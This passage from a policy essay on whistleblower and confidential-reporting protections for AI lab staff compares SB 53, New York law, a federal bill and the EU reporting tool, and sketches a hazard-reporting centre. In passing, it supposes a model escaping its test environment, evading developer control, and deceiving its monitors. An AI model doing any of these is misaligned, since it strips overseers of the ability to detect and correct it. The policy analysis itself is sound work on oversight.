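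Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should require the evaluator to tell the lab about any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order. These steps can narrow the demand or keep the notes out of public view, but they won't necessarily block the demand. The paper also mentions having lawyers review the notes or placing them in escrow with a third party. However, whoever holds the notes can be subpoenaed, and if the reviewing lawyers work for the lab, they will learn what its employees told the evaluator.

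An evaluator can offer more reliable protection by writing less down. It could leave out names, record only the facts it needs to check, and delete its notes on a fixed schedule after publishing its report. This makes its conclusions harder to verify later, and it works only if the evaluator starts before it has a duty to preserve its notes. METR, which the FTC has reportedly included in its investigation, may already have that duty.

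Stronger protection would require legislation, and Congress has passed a similar law for health research. Scientists who study sensitive subjects such as drug use can hold a certificate of confidentiality, which generally bars them from disclosing in legal proceedings any information that could identify participants, unless the participants consent. Such a law for AI evaluators could protect their interview notes while leaving the lab's own messages open to subpoena. A person injured by a model might still lose access to the frankest account of what went wrong. And if the researcher fears a prosecutor more than an evaluator, she may still raise the leak aloud rather than in writing.

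## Confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection for lab staff

If the researcher doesn't want to post about the leaky test environment in the team channel, a lab or a government could give her somewhere else to report it. The law can forbid her employer to punish her for the report. It can also limit who may read the report or use it as evidence. NASA's reporting system gives pilots some of both protections. The 2005 patient-safety Act mainly protects the report itself, while AI law so far mostly protects the person who makes it.

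If a lab can't dismiss an employee for reporting a safety concern but a plaintiff can obtain her report, the company's lawyers still have a reason to discourage her from writing it. Keeping the report confidential without protecting her job would be no better, because confidentiality is little comfort to someone who expects to be fired for reporting.

### California's rules

Under the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 (AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the Act or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. A mistaken report is still protected if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

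The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must be likely to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as the model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The researcher has seen one odd login attempt and could hardly estimate a death toll from it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research institute LawAI, warns that this threshold could itself have a chilling effect and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

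Reporting a violation may be easier. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a lab that promises isolated test environments and ignores a leak may be breaking the law. Any employee can report that under California's older, general whistleblower statute. LawAI points out that employees can also report a misleading public statement about a framework, or an incident the company failed to disclose.

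The definition of a covered employee is less clear. The Act describes someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which could mean a handful of specialists or much of the security staff. It does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to attack models in tests. A task force convened by California's governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the vote made it harder to qualify for protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

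Protection also depends on who receives the report. The chapter protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list questions to teammates without that authority, even if they could answer them, or conversations with outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss its three safety researchers for what they told METR, as two of them say, this chapter would not obviously have helped them.

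Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company has to update the reporter every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. However, nothing in the Act explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify the reporter, and LawAI thinks companies could often succeed, especially if few people have access to the channel. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere suspicion without reasonable cause could therefore be identified and have no protection from retaliation.

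If the lab punishes her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This burden matters because employers usually have another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

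A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must consider its "chilling effect on other covered employees". But the state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document.

An employee's report to the Attorney General is exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's annual summary must not compromise the employee's confidentiality. But the office may send the report to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, and no clause prevents anyone from using it as evidence.

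### New York and the federal bill

New York's AI law gives lab staff less protection than California's, but they have broader protection under the state's general employment law. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act contained whistleblower protections, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lab staff can instead rely on Labor Law Section 740, which applies to every private employer in the state. Under the terms set out in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025), the statute covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if no one has broken the law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

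Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time for a correction. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably expects her supervisor to destroy evidence.

A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would set a similar standard nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system. Employees who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Companies could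 not make staff sign these rights away or take disputes to private arbitration first.

Sayidali and colleagues use the July attack to show what the bill would change. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had told a government agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, because the danger did not obviously break any law. LawAI likewise considers protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature.

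In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not enacted the protections by late August. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect only people who report violations of federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that this adds little, since state laws already protect such reports. The draft would also suspend some state AI laws for three years, though its wording makes it unclear how many. Its Democratic co-author's office has signalled that it may strengthen the whistleblower section.

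Supporters of Grassley's bill also want changes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises lab employees, compared the bill with best practice and found that it already performs well, but wants Congress to close the remaining gaps (AIWI (2026)). One gap concerns pay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded the initiative, want the bill to name the clawing back of shares as a form of retaliation, so that employees don't have to wait years for a court to decide whether this counts as retaliation.

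### The EU's reporting tool

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online inbox for people with a professional connection to an AI company. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, attach documents and answer the office's follow-up questions, all without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public use a separate complaints form, which requires a name.

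For its first eight months, the inbox offered no legal protection, and Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that early users would be exposed to retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025)). The Directive makes employers prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. It also requires anyone who receives a report to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or trial.

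The Directive protects reports of breaches, but not reports of dangers in general. Ignoring a serious hazard could itself be a breach, however, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Geography is a larger limit, since each member state applies the Directive through its own law, and a researcher in Dublin can rely on it far more easily than one in San Francisco.

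| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Main remedies | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks; all employees for legal violations | Catastrophic risks; violations of the Act | Supervisors; colleagues able to investigate; the Attorney General; federal authorities | Damages, court orders, lawyers' fees; fines up to $10,000 | In force since January 2026 |
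| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Legal violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, then public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees, penalty up to $10,000; punitive damages if wilful | In force since January 2022 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Supervisors; colleagues able to investigate; regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Before Congress |
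| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, managers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company; national authorities; the AI Office | Set by each country | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

None of these laws stops an investigator from obtaining ordinary internal messages, but they can give a researcher a reason to write plainly. To claim protection, she has to show that she raised the danger with someone the law recognizes, and that the lab punished her afterwards. A dated message to her supervisor proves the first point far better than a remark over lunch. In the simple model of the choice to write, this adds a personal benefit to putting a warning in writing.

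### Incident reports that companies must file

Companies must report critical safety incidents whether or not an employee comes forward. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* they will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests, and both states will publish only anonymised totals.

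However, either state can use a report against the company that filed it. California's emergency office may pass a report to other state agencies and the federal government. New York's office must consider sending it to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The exemptions also apply only to public records requests, so a plaintiff could ask the company for its own copy.

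The reports will include little about what staff thought. A company has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and note whether it involved internal use of a model. Investigators will be able to use these details to decide what to subpoena next.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could affect how engineers write. The 72 hours will start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an engineer posts that a model seems to have deceived its monitors, a prosecutor could later argue that the 72 hours started with that post. General Motors had a similar deadline for safety defects, and it taught its engineers to avoid the words "safety" and "defect". From January, an AI lab's lawyers could be tempted to teach its engineers to avoid similar words.

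Congress addressed this problem in cybersecurity with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share technical details of attacks with the government and generally bars regulators from using those details to take action against a company's lawful activities. The Great American AI Act would renew the 2015 law. That law could cover the methods a model used to break into a system, but probably not an engineer's account of why nobody had tested for them.

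### What the labs promise

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven AI companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had published it the previous autumn, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation, and staff can call an anonymous hotline.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline for all kinds of misconduct.

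Anthropic's reporting channel is the clearest about what to report, because staff can compare what happened with a written policy. But a hazard that the policy didn't anticipate isn't a breach of it, so the channel may not cover it. OpenAI's broader policy and Google's code avoid this problem, though a general hotline may send a technical concern about monitoring software to someone who usually handles expenses fraud.

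A company can't promise that a court will never see a report made through its internal channel. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI demands all documents about safety concerns that staff raised, which would include such reports. OpenAI could not name an anonymous author, but it would still have to hand over the report.

No lab is known to publish figures on how often staff use these channels. The first official numbers may come from California, where the Attorney General must report each year, starting on 1 January 2027, on disclosures from covered employees. A low count could mean that labs are safe, that staff are afraid, or that few people have heard of the law.

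### A hazard-reporting channel for labs

A channel modelled on aviation's would ask what went wrong, not who broke a rule. The following invented case shows how it might work.

A lab requires every new model to pass a test of whether it misuses login credentials that it finds. One Thursday, an engineer sees that the computers for running the test are fully booked. The previous version of the model passed, so he writes "covered by earlier run" in the release checklist, and colleagues start using the new model on Friday. The following Tuesday, he learns that the new version can browse the web, which the old one couldn't. The earlier result is therefore almost no evidence of how the new version behaves, and the lab has broken a promise in its published framework.

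Lab staff who make a safety mistake should tell their team at once, and the confidential channel's rules should make clear that filing a report doesn't excuse them from doing so. They would also report the mistake to an independent centre that has no power to punish anyone. The deadline would be ten days, as in aviation, so that they report while they still remember the details and before they know whether anyone will find out. The centre needs money that no single lab controls. New York's RAISE Act is one model. It charges large developers a share of the cost of running the state's new office.

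An analyst at the centre first checks whether the report falls under an exclusion, such as a crime, a deliberate falsification or an accident that hurt someone. The engineer had written openly that he was relying on an old result, so he qualifies. If he had invented a passing score, he would get no relief. The centre must publish in advance what it does with the names of people it turns away, or nobody with a doubtful case will risk filing.

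The analyst then calls him and learns in half an hour that the checklist accepts any text, that two other teams have done what he did, and that the computers are always full on Thursdays because the lab releases models on Fridays. An anonymous form would have recorded only that someone skipped a test. The analyst sends him a dated receipt, then deletes his contact details and anything else that might identify him.

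| Detail | What the engineer reported | What other labs see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | Its name | "A frontier developer" |
| Date | 12 November 2026 | "Late 2026" |
| Test | Misuse of login credentials | "A required safety test" |
| Pressure | No free computers before a Friday release | "Limited computing capacity before a deadline" |
| Weakness | Checklist accepted a result from an older version | The same |

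Meanwhile, people at the lab are still using an untested model. Telling the lab exactly which test to run would point to the engineer, so the centre instead asks it to confirm that the current version of every model in internal use has passed its required tests. The lab finds three models that haven't, including his.

Every three months, a panel of engineers from several labs, employee representatives and a regulator's technical staff studies the de-identified reports. It finds six cases of reused results at three labs, including one engineer's embarrassing shortcut. It recommends a fix that every lab can copy, which is release software that compares the tested version with the version about to go live and stops the release if they differ.

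The following spring, a state investigator obtains the checklist by subpoena and asks who skipped the test. The engineer shows his receipt. Under the scheme, neither the state nor the lab may penalise him for the skipped test, but the state can still use the checklist against the company.

This last step is weaker than its counterpart in aviation, because AI engineers have no licence to lose and SB 53's penalties fall on companies. Engineers have more to fear from their managers than from the regulator, so they most need the lab to promise not to punish them. A government could encourage labs to make this promise by reducing the labs' penalties for hazards they promptly fix, but labs would then pay less for breaking their commitments.

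Like an embedded evaluator, the centre would need a statute to keep its notes out of court, because a promise from California's Attorney General wouldn't bind Alabama's.

### Proposals for an independent recipient

In the June 2024 letter asking for protection from retaliation, AI company employees also asked companies to set up a similar process, which would let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not describe how such an organisation would analyse reports, nor did they propose relief for people who report their own mistakes. The same year, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew on other industries to propose a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents.

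Parts of the idea already exist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The researcher could use it to ask whether a login attempt like the one she saw would normally be alarming. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But the companies decide what to share, so the agreement doesn't help an employee whose managers would prefer to share nothing.

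Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to the 2024 letter, which also asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information after other routes fail. Achiam argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive discussions if those staff might later denounce the launch. This is also a chilling effect, but it comes from whistleblowers within the company. A confidential centre should cause less of it than a right to go public, because the centre removes names and looks for causes. A product manager may still choose her words carefully if she suspects that someone in the meeting will file a report.

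### Where such a channel would fail

Removing names from a report won't hide its author if few people knew what it describes. Perhaps four people knew that the engineer had skipped the test, so his manager could guess the author one time in four, and more often by remembering who had looked worried. If the centre publishes only after receiving six similar cases, each known to four people, there are 24 possible authors, but waiting for six cases could take months. NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which makes it easy to hide one pilot, whereas a handful of AI labs might produce a few dozen. A ban on trying to identify authors, which SB 53 lacks, would help, though it couldn't stop a manager from guessing.

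The exclusions could also rule out the most useful reports. Aviation's protection from penalties covers only inadvertent violations, so it would not cover the engineer, who knew about the test and chose to skip it. Shortcuts at AI labs probably often happen this way, when a busy person knowingly breaks a rule because doing so seems safe. A lab scheme that excluded every deliberate violation would have little left to study. The airlines' own programmes exclude intentional disregard for safety, which is a better standard, although people who report can't be certain how it will be applied to them.

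As in aviation and medicine, investigators can still get the original evidence: the checklist, the computer booking records and any message in which the engineer mentioned his plan. The receipt may not reassure him much if the most damaging evidence is a message he wrote on the Thursday. An outside centre does have one advantage over a lab's own hotline. If a state demands that the lab name everyone who raised a concern, the lab can't include people whose reports it never received.

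People could also use the channel to escape the consequences of misconduct. A manager who ordered the engineer to skip the test might file a report first and claim relief. A lab might tell staff to send every awkward analysis to the centre and keep no copy. The rules can limit this by refusing relief to anyone who pressured others or who reported after learning of an investigation, and by protecting only the centre's copy. They can't stop a manager from telling staff to file a report whenever someone raises a problem in the team chat.

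The researcher's original message is the hardest case for a confidential reporting channel. She wanted to know whether a login attempt mattered, and a colleague might have told her within minutes. By the time she has filled in a form and spoken to an analyst, the test may be over. She may also never file, because she isn't sure there is anything to report. Hospital staff did not report most patient harm for much the same reason.

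A scheme could extend its relief to messages sent before the report. If an employee filed within ten days, neither her employer nor a regulator could penalise her for what she had posted about the same problem. In the simple model, when outsiders read half of all messages, a plain warning is worth 110 − 500h to her and a hedged one 88 − 100h, where h is the chance that being read harms her. She writes plainly if h is below 0.055, so relief would have to cut h by nearly half from its original 0.1. That seems possible if she mainly fears her manager or a regulator, but the relief would leave the company's own liability unchanged.
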